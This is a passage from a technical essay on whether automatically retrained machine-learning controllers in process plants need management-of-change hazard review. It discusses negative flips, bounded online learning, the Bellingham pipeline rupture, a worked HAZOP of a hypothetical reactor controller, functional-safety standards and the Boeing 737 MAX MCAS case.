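- *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six speech-recognition models that differ only in their seed. Their word error rates were within 0.04 points of each other on clean recordings from the familiar collection, but spread over 8.57 points on a different collection. None of the six had simply trained badly.
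- *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a competition entry, describes two models with identical scores that disagreed on 17 of 1,000 test items. With one seed, the score also seemed to improve steadily as the training set grew from 2,000 to 3,000 items. With three new seeds, the average hardly moved.

The competition result suggests that a better score after retraining on more data may be luck. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that in medical imaging, variation between seeds means more evidence is needed to claim that one model beats another.

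These experiments show that two models with identical code and nearly identical scores can still behave differently. None of the experiments involved a plant controller, so their percentages are not estimates for one.

### Negative flips

When a plant replaces one model with another, asking which cases get worse is more direct than asking about underspecification, which concerns the models a pipeline could have produced. A negative flip is a case that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative-flip rate as the fraction of all test cases that are negative flips.

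Cases that both models get wrong count towards both error rates, so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other:

$$\text{new error rate} - \text{old error rate} = \text{negative-flip rate} - \text{positive-flip rate}$$

Suppose retraining cuts a model's error rate from 5.0 to 4.5 per cent, while 2.0 per cent of cases become newly wrong. The positive-flip rate must then be 2.5 per cent. In 100,000 decisions, the results are:

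| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 93,000 | 2,000 | 95,000 |
| Old model wrong | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Total | 95,500 | 4,500 | 100,000 |

The new model makes 500 fewer errors than the old one, so it would pass a release gate that checks only the error rate. But 2,000 of its 4,500 errors are in cases the old model got right. These may be more dangerous than the errors they replace, because operators who know the old model's weak spots have no reason to watch for the new ones.

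Measured flip rates can be higher than in this example. When Yan and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice on the same data, the error rate rose only from 30.24 to 30.29 per cent, but 6.44 per cent of the test images were negative flips. Doubling the training data reduced the error rate from 28.58 to 23.65 per cent, but 3.98 per cent of images were still negative flips. Negative flips also occurred when the new training started from the old model's parameters.

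Language models show similar losses. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates within families of small open models, with average accuracy gains of 4 to 20 points. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125 problems, depending on the update. The new versions failed 10 to 17 of those. Sheng and Lu count flips only among cases the old model got right, so the same number of flips gives a higher rate than under Yan and colleagues' method. In the worked example, the rate would be 2.1 per cent instead of 2.0. The updates they studied also involved much more than retraining with unchanged settings.

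If engineers could predict which cases would flip, they could review only those. Yan and colleagues found that flips tend to occur where models are uncertain, but uncertainty did not clearly separate flips from other cases. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that in extreme cases even confident, correct answers can flip. Sheng and Lu tried several warning signs and found none that worked best across all tasks and updates. When they sent the riskiest 10 per cent of cases back to the old model, there was a clear net gain in only one of the three examples they highlight.

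A model can also become more fragile without making new errors on the original test. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) treats this loss of robustness as a separate kind of regression. The plant equivalent might be a controller that still responds correctly to clean readings but has become more sensitive to sensor noise.

Engineers can reduce flips during training. Yan and colleagues penalised the new model for departing from the old one's outputs, more heavily where the old model had been right. In the experiment with the same data, this cut the negative-flip rate from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent and raised the new model's error rate from 30.29 to 30.47 per cent.

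Controllers need a different definition, because a valve position is rarely just right or wrong. A negative flip could be a combination of starting condition and disturbance, such as a high level followed by a surge in feed, in which the old controller kept the plant inside its limits and the new one does not. Engineers could count these combinations in a simulator, though the count would be reliable only if the simulator were accurate and the disturbances well chosen.

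### What should trigger a review

A plant should treat a retrained model as a change unless the model's specification describes the behaviour the plant needs. Such a specification could list disturbances that every version must handle, limit the model's actions and cap the number of negative flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that required the negative-flip rate to be zero, or at most a chosen constant, and approximated this requirement in training. But even a version with no negative flips on the test cases may behave differently in untested conditions, and the plant would still have to test every version before exempting it.

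Retraining can count as a change without requiring a full hazard study every month. OSHA suggests that a checklist, reviewed by an authorised person, may be enough when the impact is "minor and well understood". A high test score alone doesn't meet that condition, because someone has to compare the old and new versions and know where they differ.

Besides retraining, Bradley lists configuration changes, new computing platforms and supplier updates as ways a model's behaviour can change. The table shows the same thinking applied to a process plant.

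| Trigger | Example | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| New data | The training set now includes last winter | Do the data still cover start-ups and upsets? |
| Labels (the answers the model learns from) | The laboratory adopts a new purity test | Do old and new results mean the same thing? |
| Preprocessing | Software fills gaps in readings with the last known value | Could a dead sensor now look like a steady one? |
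| Objective | The cost function gives more weight to saving steam | Will the plant run closer to a limit? |
| Numerical precision | A new computer stores parameters with fewer digits | Do actions or response times change? |
| Sensors | A new thermometer reads slightly higher | Did the model depend on the old sensor's bias? |
| Prompts | An engineer rewrites the instructions for a language model that advises operators | Does it still warn them about the same hazards? |
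| Limits | The controller may now open a valve to 80 per cent instead of 60 | What could happen at 80 per cent? |
| The plant itself | A new catalyst goes in and the model stays the same | Does the training data still describe this plant? |

A new sensor can pass the replacement-in-kind test and still cause problems for a model that uses its readings. Suppose a thermometer's specification allows an error of ±1°C. The old instrument read 0.8°C low and the new one reads 0.8°C high. Both meet the specification, so the rules allow maintenance staff to swap them without a review, but the model's input shifts by 1.6°C. A conventional controller would receive the same shifted reading, but engineers can usually work out how it will respond. To catch the problem, the plant needs a list of the instruments each model uses, with a note that replacing one requires a check of the model.

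The last row of the table is the reverse trigger, which is easy to miss because the plant changes and the model does not. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI that acts through physical machines, warns that changes in hardware, calibration, human behaviour or the task can alter risk. Evidence gathered for one configuration may no longer hold after a material change. If the Yokkaichi model did stay in use after a plant modification, a reviewer should have asked for evidence that it still suited the modified plant.

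The same reasoning applies to restoring an earlier model, which may not be a replacement in kind even though every parameter is identical to one that the plant has already approved. AXA warns that staff may have adjusted the process to compensate for wear in the old part, so even an identical new part may no longer suit the process. Likewise, a model from six months ago may suit the plant as it was then. Restoring it may still be the best choice in an emergency, provided that someone checks what else has changed.

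Sometimes the plant changes so gradually that there is no specific event to record. Bradley suggests setting a threshold for drift in advance and treating a sustained breach as a trigger. He also wants a documented assessment whenever drift is the reason for retraining, because drift indicates that conditions have moved away from those anticipated in the original validation. An automated pipeline may simply retrain the model when it detects drift, and the plant then loses a useful warning.

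### Controllers that keep learning

Continuous online adaptation poses a harder problem. In a simple case, the controller updates its parameters $\theta$ after each measurement:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\, g(\theta_t, d_t)$$

Here $d_t$ is the latest data, $g$ is the learning rule's correction, and $\eta$ is the step size. If every update counted as a change, a controller that learned once a minute would generate 1,440 change forms a day. But the controller could end up behaving nothing like the one the plant approved if no update counted.

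It is more practical to review the learning rule and its bounds than each parameter value. Plants already treat operators in a similar way. OSHA says operators need flexibility to keep the plant safe within established limits on pressure, temperature and flow, but operation outside those limits requires review. AXA similarly classes raising a temperature within specified limits as a replacement in kind. Neither was writing about learning algorithms, so this is an analogy and not an existing exemption.

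Another precedent is the integral term in an ordinary PID controller, which changes continuously as past errors accumulate. Engineers approve the formula, and nobody treats each new value as a modification. Learned parameters could be seen as similar numbers that change more slowly, but their effect is harder to predict. An engineer can work out what the integral term will do at its largest permitted value. A neural network may have thousands of parameters, and an engineer who limits how far they move still knows little about how far the valve will move.

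It is therefore more useful to bound the actions. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the valve signal that the originally approved controller would give in state $x$. Fixed software outside the learning system could keep the actual signal $u$ within a band around it:

$$\pi_0(x) - \delta \;\le\; u \;\le\; \pi_0(x) + \delta$$

Reviewers could ask what would happen if the signal stayed at either edge of the band for several hours, instead of having to predict what the controller will learn. Even a narrow band may not be safe. If a vessel's outlet valve stays slightly too far closed, a little more liquid will enter than leave, and the level will keep rising until something else stops it.

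The review would also have to cover which data the controller may learn from and when it must stop learning. If a level sensor sticks at one value, for example, the controller could learn that moving the valve has no effect. Any later change to the learning rule, the step size $\eta$ or the width of the band $\delta$ would go through management of change as usual.

This approach works best when the plant needs only small corrections. Over a year, the approved controller might become a poor reference as the catalyst ages, and the learning controller would spend more and more time at the edge of its band. Engineers would then want to move the band. Moving it would be a change with a date and a person proposing it, so the ordinary procedure could begin.

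## Why automated retraining can escape review

A plant may count every retrained model as a change and still review very few of them, because reviewers depend on someone telling them that a change is coming. The documented reasons why nobody might tell them come from studies of machine-learning teams in other industries and from audits of ordinary changes at plants. The claim that learned controllers would escape review for the same reasons is an inference.

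### Nobody proposes the change

*Keys to Avoid Making A Dog's Breakfast Out of Your MOC System* (Tew, Waugh and colleagues, 2014) describes the management of change procedure at Irving Oil's refinery in New Brunswick, Canada. The procedure starts when a person, the originator, recognises that a job is a change and submits a request. The hazard assessment, specialist reviews and final approval come only after that request. An automated retraining pipeline has no originator, because a timer or a drift alarm starts the job. The engineer who set the timer may have done so two years earlier.

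Timers of this kind are well documented outside process plants. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, interviewed 18 engineers who kept models running in fields such as banking, advertising and autonomous vehicles. Their teams retrained models at intervals from an hour to a few months, and none reported a scientific method for choosing the interval. One team started each run as soon as the last one finished, because training took three or four hours. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) notes that teams often trigger updates on fixed schedules or at fixed drift thresholds.

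If a change has no originator, there may also be nobody to explain its technical basis, which is the first matter the US rule requires a plant to address. Brower-Sinning writes in *Improving Automated Retraining of Machine-Learning Models* that a data scientist retraining by hand compares the old and new data, finds where the model performed badly, and chooses which data to train on. Automated pipelines usually skip these steps and refit the old model to the new data without information about why it performed badly. If the cause at a plant were a sticking valve, the retrained model could learn to compensate for it, and nobody would send a fitter to inspect it.

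Work on pipes has built-in delays, since someone has to order parts and shut off the line. Tew and colleagues point out that a programming change takes effect as soon as someone makes it, sometimes before the people it affects know about it. They recommend a special pre-startup review for such changes. In telecoms, TM Forum's *AIOps Change Management* (2020) similarly warns that models may change by themselves in service and so bypass controls designed for traditional software, though the warning doesn't show how often this happens.

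### Retraining looks like maintenance

Some engineers in the 2022 interviews thought of retraining as routine upkeep. One, at a cybersecurity company that retrained its model every day, said, "You don't really need to worry about if your model has gone stale". Several others said that frequent retraining handled slow drift. If people see retraining as the way to keep a model working as before, a change form will seem unnecessary to them.

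Plant staff could easily reach the same view. Hoff writes in *The "Projectness" of MOC* that most change requests concern physical alterations to a facility. Staff therefore have less practice at recognising other kinds of change. They also struggle with the familiar kinds. In *Practical experience with Management of Change*, Laughland (2018) lists the lack of a clear definition of a change among the problems that his consultancy keeps finding in audits. When OSHA inspected US refineries between 2007 and 2011, it issued 92 citations for breaches of the management of change rules, 39 of them for failing to establish or implement a procedure at all.

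Retraining may need review even if it is called maintenance. *MOC System Design*, training material on OSHA's website, includes changes to maintenance requirements among those a plant should manage, such as a longer interval between inspections or a different lubricant for a compressor. By analogy, monthly retraining would be maintenance, while a switch to weekly retraining would be a change. The analogy works only if each retraining returns the model to a known condition, as fresh oil does for a bearing, and the experiments on underspecification give good reason to doubt that retraining does this.

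### One team owns the pipeline and another owns the hazard

Automated retraining may escape review because different people understand the model and the hazard. This is an inference from how companies tend to divide the work. Data scientists at head office might run the pipeline, while the plant manager is responsible for the hazard. The data scientists can see that the prediction error has fallen, but they may not know that the model's output sets the flow into a vessel with little spare relief capacity. The operators know the vessel well but may not know that the model has been updated.

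In the nearest documented problem, Laughland found that companies often hire outside contractors to design very large projects, and that these contractors start work without knowing the plant's change procedure. Even insiders have trouble finding the right reviewers. At Irving Oil, the person in charge of a change chooses reviewers from 28 disciplines based on the type of change, but often gets the type wrong. A data scientist who has never worked on the process would probably do worse.

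Tew and colleagues also report that some staff deliberately avoided sending requests to reviewers who might object. A team that builds a retraining pipeline without consulting such reviewers also avoids their objections to every later version of the model, perhaps without meaning to.

### A passed test stands in for a hazard review

A release gate produces a record with a date, a version number, a score and the word "passed", which looks a lot like an approval. But the gate only compares the score with a threshold, while in a hazard review, reviewers consider what would happen at the plant if the model were wrong. Plant staff could confuse the two, although this is an inference. For example, a manager who saw 50 passes in a row could believe that somebody had considered the hazards.

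Teams can design tests around hazards that someone has already identified. A manager working on autonomous vehicles told Shankar and colleagues that the company no longer relied only on average scores and now also tested chosen scenarios, because "you can't hit pedestrians". Many of the other engineers stressed business measures such as clicks or subscriptions.

The software team's review may also miss a retrained model. Engineers in the study said colleagues checked code before it went into production, but a scheduled retraining does not change the code, so it might not trigger a code review.

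### A skipped review usually costs nothing

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the timing of retraining as a trade-off between the cost of retraining and the cost of the model's mistakes. People at a plant can see both costs. For example, a stale controller wastes steam, which shows up on the monthly bill. Skipping a hazard review, by contrast, saves time and almost never does visible harm. Staff told Laughland's auditors that they "just want to get the job done", and he worries that people will bypass a procedure they consider bureaucratic.

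Accident records do little to correct this impression. Laughland searched the European Union's database of major industrial accidents and found that only 4 of 891 reports were explicitly about management of change. In all four, nobody had used the procedure. He found such a low number hard to believe and thought the reports were generally very poor.

Experience can mislead managers about the risk of skipping reviews. Suppose each unreviewed update has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an accident that costs £50 million. The average cost is £500 per update, or £1 million a year for a plant that makes 2,000 updates a year. Yet the first accident would take 50 years to happen, on average, so a manager who skipped the reviews would seem to have made the right decision for most of a career.

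### The number of reviews

A plant with 40 models that retrain every week would make 2,080 updates a year, or about eight every working day. Irving Oil's refinery generates about 500 change requests a quarter, or 2,000 a year, which Tew and colleagues call typical for a refinery of its size. Reviewing every retrained model would therefore roughly double the number of reviews at such a refinery. If each model review took four people half an hour, these reviews would take 4,160 person-hours a year, more than two full-time jobs.

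The refinery was already struggling to review its changes. The same few experts had to review most of them, which led to backlogs and to approvals without proper review. Some final approvers approved changes with intolerable risks. Staff sometimes made a change before anyone had approved it, then cancelled or closed the request. The refinery also had no regular audit to show how many changes escaped the procedure altogether. Two of the paper's authors worked there, which makes its frank account more convincing.

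The figure of 40 models is only an illustration, and the Yokkaichi plant described earlier had a single learned controller for two valves. Retraining 40 models monthly would require 480 reviews a year, which is more manageable but would still add about a quarter to the refinery's review load. A plant facing that many extra reviews is likely to look for an exemption, and it can get one by classifying retraining as maintenance.

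### What machine-learning teams do in practice

People may still monitor models that are retrained automatically. Ten of the 18 engineers in the 2022 study worked at organisations that released new models or model changes in stages and checked the results at each stage. An engineer at an autonomous-vehicle company said the team would rather hold a model back than release a bad one. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) cites later work by the same research group as evidence that practitioners routinely monitor their models, refer problems to people and reverse bad releases.

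Some firms now automate much of the work but leave the final decision to a person. *AutoLR* (2026) describes a system that has completed 1,586 evaluations in experiments on online recommendation models. Engineers set its objectives and the metrics it must not worsen, and they decide what goes into production. However, the system runs research experiments rather than scheduled retraining.

Interviews with 18 people, none of whom worked at a process plant, cannot show how often retrained models go live without human review. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, but about monitoring models in service. They preferred automated monitoring but complained about the extra work of setting it up and managing it. These studies do not focus on industrial plants, so they leave the rate of unreviewed releases there unknown.

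### The pipeline rupture at Bellingham

A 1999 pipeline accident, which involved no machine learning, shows what can happen when someone does data work on a live control system. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the accident in its official report, *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington, June 10, 1999* (2002).

The Olympic Pipe Line Company ran about 400 miles of fuel pipeline from a control room in Renton, Washington. Controllers there started pumps and moved valves through a computer system with one main computer and one backup. Shortly before 3 p.m. on 10 June, an employee working as system administrator added records for pump vibration data to the system's historical database. He was normally a pipeline controller and had no formal training in the computer system. The system's configuration allowed him to make the change on the main computer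 while it was running the pipeline.

At about 3.10 p.m. the computer began to log errors. The administrator checked his records, found nothing wrong and left the room for about 15 minutes without telling the controllers. One controller was switching a delivery of petrol from one terminal to another, which normally made the pressure rise. Controllers usually responded by starting a second pump at an unstaffed station downstream. He sent the command just before 3.19, but the computer did not carry it out. He then telephoned an electrician at another station, who shut down a pump by hand.

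It was not enough, and the pressure kept building. A safety valve at the Bayview terminal then closed and blocked the flow. Just upstream of the valve, the pressure jumped from 215 to 1,494 pounds per square inch in about a minute. The pipe burst 18 minutes after the first errors, at about 3.28. About 237,000 gallons of petrol escaped into a creek in Bellingham and caught fire about an hour and a half later, killing two 10-year-old boys and an 18-year-old man.

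The backup computer was little help because it automatically copied the main computer's database, including the new records. The administrator said it never came up fully working. The system recovered after a supervisor deleted the records. The control room staff did not realise that the pipe had burst, and they restarted the pipeline at about 4.15. Olympic estimated that about a third of the petrol escaped during the restart.

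The database work was one of several causes. A contractor's excavators had damaged the pipe years earlier, and Olympic had misjudged inspection results showing a problem. Bayview also had a wrongly configured relief valve. The NTSB thought an undamaged pipe would probably have withstood the pressure, and concluded that the controller could probably have prevented the surge if the computer had responded. The link between the new records and the computer's slowdown is likely but unproven, because investigators repeatedly entered faulty records and could not reproduce the slowdown.

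The administrator probably saw this as a small clerical job. A reviewer could have asked what the controllers would do if the computer stopped responding during a change of delivery. The same question applies to a retraining job that shares a computer with the controller. At Olympic, all authorised users shared one login, which let any task take all of the computer's capacity and meant the system kept no record of who had done what.

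Olympic had become used to another warning. In the six months before the accident, high pressure had closed the safety valve at Bayview 41 times, and each time the controllers had kept the pressure low enough for the pipe to survive. The company did not treat the closures as abnormal because the valve was working as designed. Two well-known accounts explain how people come to accept such warnings. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) that pressure to cut costs and effort gradually moves everyday work towards the limit of what is safe, and that people may not notice the limit until they cross it. Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines how American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. He describes a process he calls practical drift, in which each group slowly adapts the written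 rules to its own work, and this causes no trouble until the groups have to rely on one another. Unreviewed retraining could become normal in the same way. If a team skips one review to meet a deadline and nothing happens, the next is easier to skip, and after a year of uneventful updates the team may have stopped following the written procedure.

### The case for fewer approvals

Research on software companies suggests that outside approval may not make changes safer. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, a guide from a software delivery research programme that is now part of Google, advises companies to replace approval by outside boards with review by colleagues and automated tests. The research relies on surveys of people who work with software, who report their own organisations' practices and results. It compares these practices with measures of speed and reliability, including how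 often a company releases changes, how long it takes to restore service after a failure, and what share of changes fail.

The best-known result comes from the 2018 book *Accelerate*, by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim. Companies that needed approval from a manager or an outside board released changes less often and recovered from failures more slowly than other companies, and their changes failed about as often. The book calls such approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". According to *Management Practices for Software*, a set of study notes on the book, requiring approval only for high-risk changes made no significant difference to performance.

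DORA's explanation is that slow approval encourages teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier, and it reports that its 2019 data supported this. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a study from finance which found that approval boards passed more than 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and that some firms' boards rejected none in 2019. The high approval rate could mean that staff fixed weak proposals before the meeting or that the boards did very little. The rubber-stamping at Irving Oil suggests that plants have the same problem.

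These are correlations, so companies with unreliable systems may have added approvals in response to failures. Even if the findings are right for software companies, they may not apply to plants, where some failures cannot be undone. The share of changes that fail counts a slow web page and a burst pipe as one failure each. If 1 per cent of 2,080 updates failed, that would be about 21 failures a year. For a website, that might mean 21 short outages. At a plant, in the worst case, each failure would require the safety instrumented system to step in, and if that system failed once in every 100 demands, it would fail about once every five years. Most bad updates would do far less harm, but plant staff need to identify the ones that could lead to such a failure.

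The argument for small batches is also weaker for retraining, because weekly updates are not necessarily small. Changing ten lines of code usually affects only part of a program, so a colleague can check the change, but retraining can alter every parameter even when the new data are almost the same as the old. The negative-flip experiments showed that retraining on the same data can turn right answers into wrong ones.

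DORA's approach also needs quick feedback, so that a team can catch a bad change soon after release. One engineer in finance told Shankar and colleagues that feedback on a model's predictions always arrived at least two weeks late. A team that retrained weekly would have replaced the model twice before learning how well it had worked. The corrosion at the Humber refinery took about 20 years to burst the pipe, while the controllers at Bellingham had 18 minutes. Restoring an old version would come too late for a failure like Humber's and might be too slow for one like Bellingham's.

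Still, the Bellingham accident does not clearly support approval boards. *Accelerate* recommends light review by colleagues even for database changes, combined with automated tests that can reject a bad change. The NTSB similarly wanted companies to test such changes on a separate computer and have trained staff review the results before anyone touched the live system. The administrator at Olympic had neither the tests nor the review.

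Despite its advice about boards, DORA says high-risk changes should get extra scrutiny, and it lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake. A plant could follow this advice by sorting its models according to the worst harm each could cause. Suppose 5 of the 40 models move valves on hazardous equipment and the rest only forecast demand or prices. The plant could rely on automated tests and checks by colleagues for the 35 forecasting models, and send updates to the other 5 to people who understand the process. That would mean 260 of these expert reviews a year instead of 2,080. The plant would need to check the sorting again whenever someone found a new use for a model.

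## Reviewing the hazards of a model change

After a plant decides to review a retrained model, someone has to work out what could go wrong with it. For physical changes, plants often use a HAZOP, the team study of deviations introduced earlier. A HAZOP also works for part of a model change, but it cannot handle the cause of a bad output.

### How a HAZOP works

A HAZOP team usually includes a process engineer, an instrument engineer, an operator and a trained leader. They divide the plant into sections, such as one pipe or one vessel, and write down what each section should do. They then combine guide words (no, more, less, reverse, late, other than) with quantities such as flow or temperature. Each combination that makes sense is a deviation, such as "less flow" when less coolant flows than intended.

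For every deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would happen if nobody intervened, and which safeguards already exist. If the safeguards look too weak, the team recommends an action. If nobody can think of a credible cause, the team normally drops the deviation.

### A hypothetical study of a retrained controller

This example uses an invented plant and numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A reactor runs at 80°C and gives off 500 kilowatts of heat. Water flows through a jacket around it, and a learned controller sets the flow. The safe operating limit is 95°C. At that temperature, the safety instrumented system stops the feed and opens an emergency water supply.

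At the end of March a pipeline retrains the controller on the last 90 days of data. In that period the cooling water arrived at between 6 and 14°C, but in July it will arrive at 25°C. The heat that the water removes is

$$Q = F\,c\,(T_{out} - T_{in})$$

where $F$ is the flow, $c$ is the heat capacity of water (4.2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree), and $T_{in}$ and $T_{out}$ are the temperatures at which the water enters and leaves. If it always leaves at 40°C, the reactor needs 4.6 kilograms a second when the water arrives at 14°C and 7.9 when it arrives at 25°C. The training data therefore contain no steady running at anything like the flow the reactor will need in July.

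The team's worksheet for the coolant flow might look like this:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible causes | Consequence | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No coolant | Pump stops; controller closes the valve | Temperature rises quickly | Low-flow alarm; safety instrumented system |
| Less | Too little coolant | Valve sticks; controller asks for too little | Temperature rises gradually | High-temperature alarm; safety instrumented system |
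| More | Too much coolant | Valve sticks open; controller asks for too much | Reaction slows, and unreacted feed builds up and may later react all at once | None that measures unreacted feed |
| Late | Flow rises too late | Slow sensor; controller responds slowly | Temperature overshoots | High-temperature alarm; safety instrumented system |
| Other than | Flow follows a false reading | Thermometer sticks; controller relies on it | Reactor runs too hot or too cold | Separate thermometer for the safety instrumented system |

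The team can also estimate how serious a deviation is. Suppose that in July the controller never sets the water flow above 4.6 kilograms a second. The water would remove 290 kilowatts and leave 210 in the reactor. If the reactor holds 10 tonnes of a liquid with a heat capacity of 2.5 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, it would warm by half a degree a minute and reach 95°C in about half an hour. The estimate is rough because each kilogram of slower water would be warmer when it left the jacket and so would remove more heat, while the reaction would speed up as the temperature rose.

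The team did not need to look inside the model to fill in that table. They could also find the cool-weather problem if someone brought a summary of the training data to the meeting, because the highest water temperature in the data is 14°C and any operator knows that summer water is warmer.

The difficulty is that each entry about the controller in the causes column only restates the deviation. An engineer could calculate a PID controller's response to 25°C water from its three constants and a model of the reactor, but nobody can tell from the learned controller's parameters whether it will raise the flow far enough in July. It might, if it has learned to add water whenever the reactor warms up. The team has thought of this case, so they can at least try it in a simulator.

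A guide-word review can miss a cause that nobody thinks of. Suppose that operators happened to cut the feed one winter whenever a certain transfer pump was out for maintenance. The controller could have learned from that winter's data to reduce the coolant when the pump stops. If the pump stopped in July with the feed at full rate, the controller would still reduce the coolant. No guide word leads a team to that connection. Because of underspecification, next month's version of the controller might lack the connection or have learned a different one.

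If the team cannot identify a cause for a deviation, it cannot estimate how often the deviation will happen or whether the new version makes it more likely. The team also loses its usual reason for dropping a deviation, so it would have to treat every flow the controller can request as one it might request at the worst moment.

### Reviewing the boundary

A defender of learned controllers could reply that HAZOP teams have never looked far inside a controller. For an ordinary control loop, the team often records only that the loop fails, then discusses what protects the plant when it does. On this view, the approach suggested earlier for controllers that keep learning suits any learned controller. Reviewers would examine the fixed equipment and software around the model thoroughly once, then let the model change many times. This would also remove most of the extra work that weekly retraining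 creates.

An output limit is the simplest such boundary, but it takes some thought to choose one. A minimum flow of 4 kilograms a second would suit the reactor in winter and remove only half of its heat in July. A minimum of 8 would be enough in July, but would overcool the reactor in winter. The minimum therefore has to follow the temperature of the water:

$$F_{min} = \frac{Q}{c\,(40 - T_{in})}$$

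Any engineer can check this formula, and in practice would set the limit slightly below it to leave the controller some room. Safety now depends mostly on the formula, while the learned controller makes small adjustments around it. That may be a good arrangement, but it reduces what the plant can gain from learning.

A rate limit restricts how fast the controller can move the coolant valve, which gives operators time to notice a bad decision. The limit should be stricter for closing the valve than for opening it, because the controller has little need to close it quickly but may need to open it quickly when the reaction speeds up.

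Fallback control means handing over to a conventional controller when something looks wrong. The trigger could be a reactor temperature of 85°C, or an input outside the range of the training data, such as water warmer than 14°C. The second trigger would prevent the July problem, but it would also switch off the learned controller for the whole summer. It checks each reading separately, so it would miss an unusual combination of ordinary readings, such as the stopped pump and the full feed. The plant also has to keep the conventional controller tuned, even though that controller seldom runs the reactor.

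The safety instrumented system is behind all of these. It needs its own thermometer, logic and valves, because if it shared a sensor with the controller, one wrong reading could cause a control error and disable the protection at the same time. Google's cooling system and the Yokkaichi controller operate inside boundaries of this general kind.

### What the boundary leaves uncovered

A boundary limits how much harm one bad decision can do, but it doesn't limit how often the model makes one. Each time the reactor reaches 95°C, it places a demand on the safety instrumented system, which occasionally fails to act. If $D$ is the number of demands a year and $p$ is the chance of failure on each demand, the expected number of accidents a year is

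$$A = D\,p$$

Suppose the old controller places a demand on the safety instrumented system once in ten years, and the system fails once in 100 demands. Accidents would then happen about once in 1,000 years. If a retrained version causes one demand a year, accidents would happen about once in 100 years, even though the protective equipment is unchanged and every limit works as designed.

The plant's staff might be slow to notice. At one demand a year, the first would come after a year on average, and a pipeline that retrains monthly would have replaced the model a dozen times by then. A team could get an earlier warning by counting how often the temperature passes 85 or 90°C.

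The "more" row of the worksheet shows a different gap. When the controller overcools the reactor, the temperature stays well below 95°C and the flow may stay within its limits, so no safeguard reacts while unreacted feed accumulates. By the time the temperature rises, the vessel may hold too much feed for the emergency water to handle. Here the boundary needs a limit on unreacted feed, which the plant would have to estimate from a heat balance. Reviewing the boundary still depends on the HAZOP, because somebody has to think of a hazard before setting a limit on it.

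Limits on single valves can also miss dangerous combinations. If one model sets both the feed and the coolant, each may be within its own range while the two together are unsafe. A controller that moves a valve more often than its predecessor did may gradually wear it out without crossing any limit. Even a successful trip adds risk, because the plant then has to restart, and the by-pass at Flixborough failed during a restart.

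### What the functional-safety standards require

Engineers call this kind of protection functional safety, meaning safety that depends on equipment doing the right thing at the right time. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for it, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to safety instrumented systems in process plants. Both require authorisation and an analysis of how the change affects safety before anyone modifies a safety system. If the change affects safety, the engineers must go back to the earliest stage of the work that it touches, which could be the hazard analysis, and repeat the later stages from there.

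These rules cover the protective system, whereas a learned controller normally belongs to the ordinary control system, so retraining it would not trigger them directly. But retraining can change the demand rate on the protective system. IEC 61511 does not let designers assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, and the old controller in the example was close to that limit. Designers use such a figure to choose how reliable the protective system must be. A retrained model that causes a demand every year invalidates that choice. The standard also calls for plants to record actual demands and compare them with the assumption, which would eventually reveal the problem.

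The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI for fault correction inside the protective system at the top three of its four safety levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI more broadly and distinguishes AI that is part of a safety function from AI that is outside one but can still affect it, for instance by changing how often the plant needs it to act. The reactor controller is in the second group. The report also sorts AI technology by whether engineers can assure it with existing standards, with additional methods, or with no method currently known. As a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been drafting a follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that is meant to include requirements.

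### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boundary review works only if someone repeats it when the boundary moves. In the well-documented case of the 737 MAX, Boeing gave a control function more authority without fully renewing the hazard assessment. The function was conventional software without learning, so engineers could read exactly what it would do.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher, which made its nose more likely to pitch up. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to the 2020 final report of the US House Transportation Committee, the original version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only in high-speed conditions that airline flights do not normally meet. In March 2016, a year before certification,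 test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing then allowed MCAS to act at lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

After a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed, Indonesian investigators examined Boeing's hazard assessment. Their report, quoted in Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), found that Boeing had considered only three seconds of unintended stabiliser movement, or up to 0.81 degrees. At that speed, the stabiliser would take about nine seconds to reach the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing had also not considered repeated activations. It rated the failure "Major", which did not require a more rigorous analysis, according to the Indonesian conclusions quoted by AirInsight. AirlineRatings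 adds that, because of this rating, Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees or repeated activations in a simulator.

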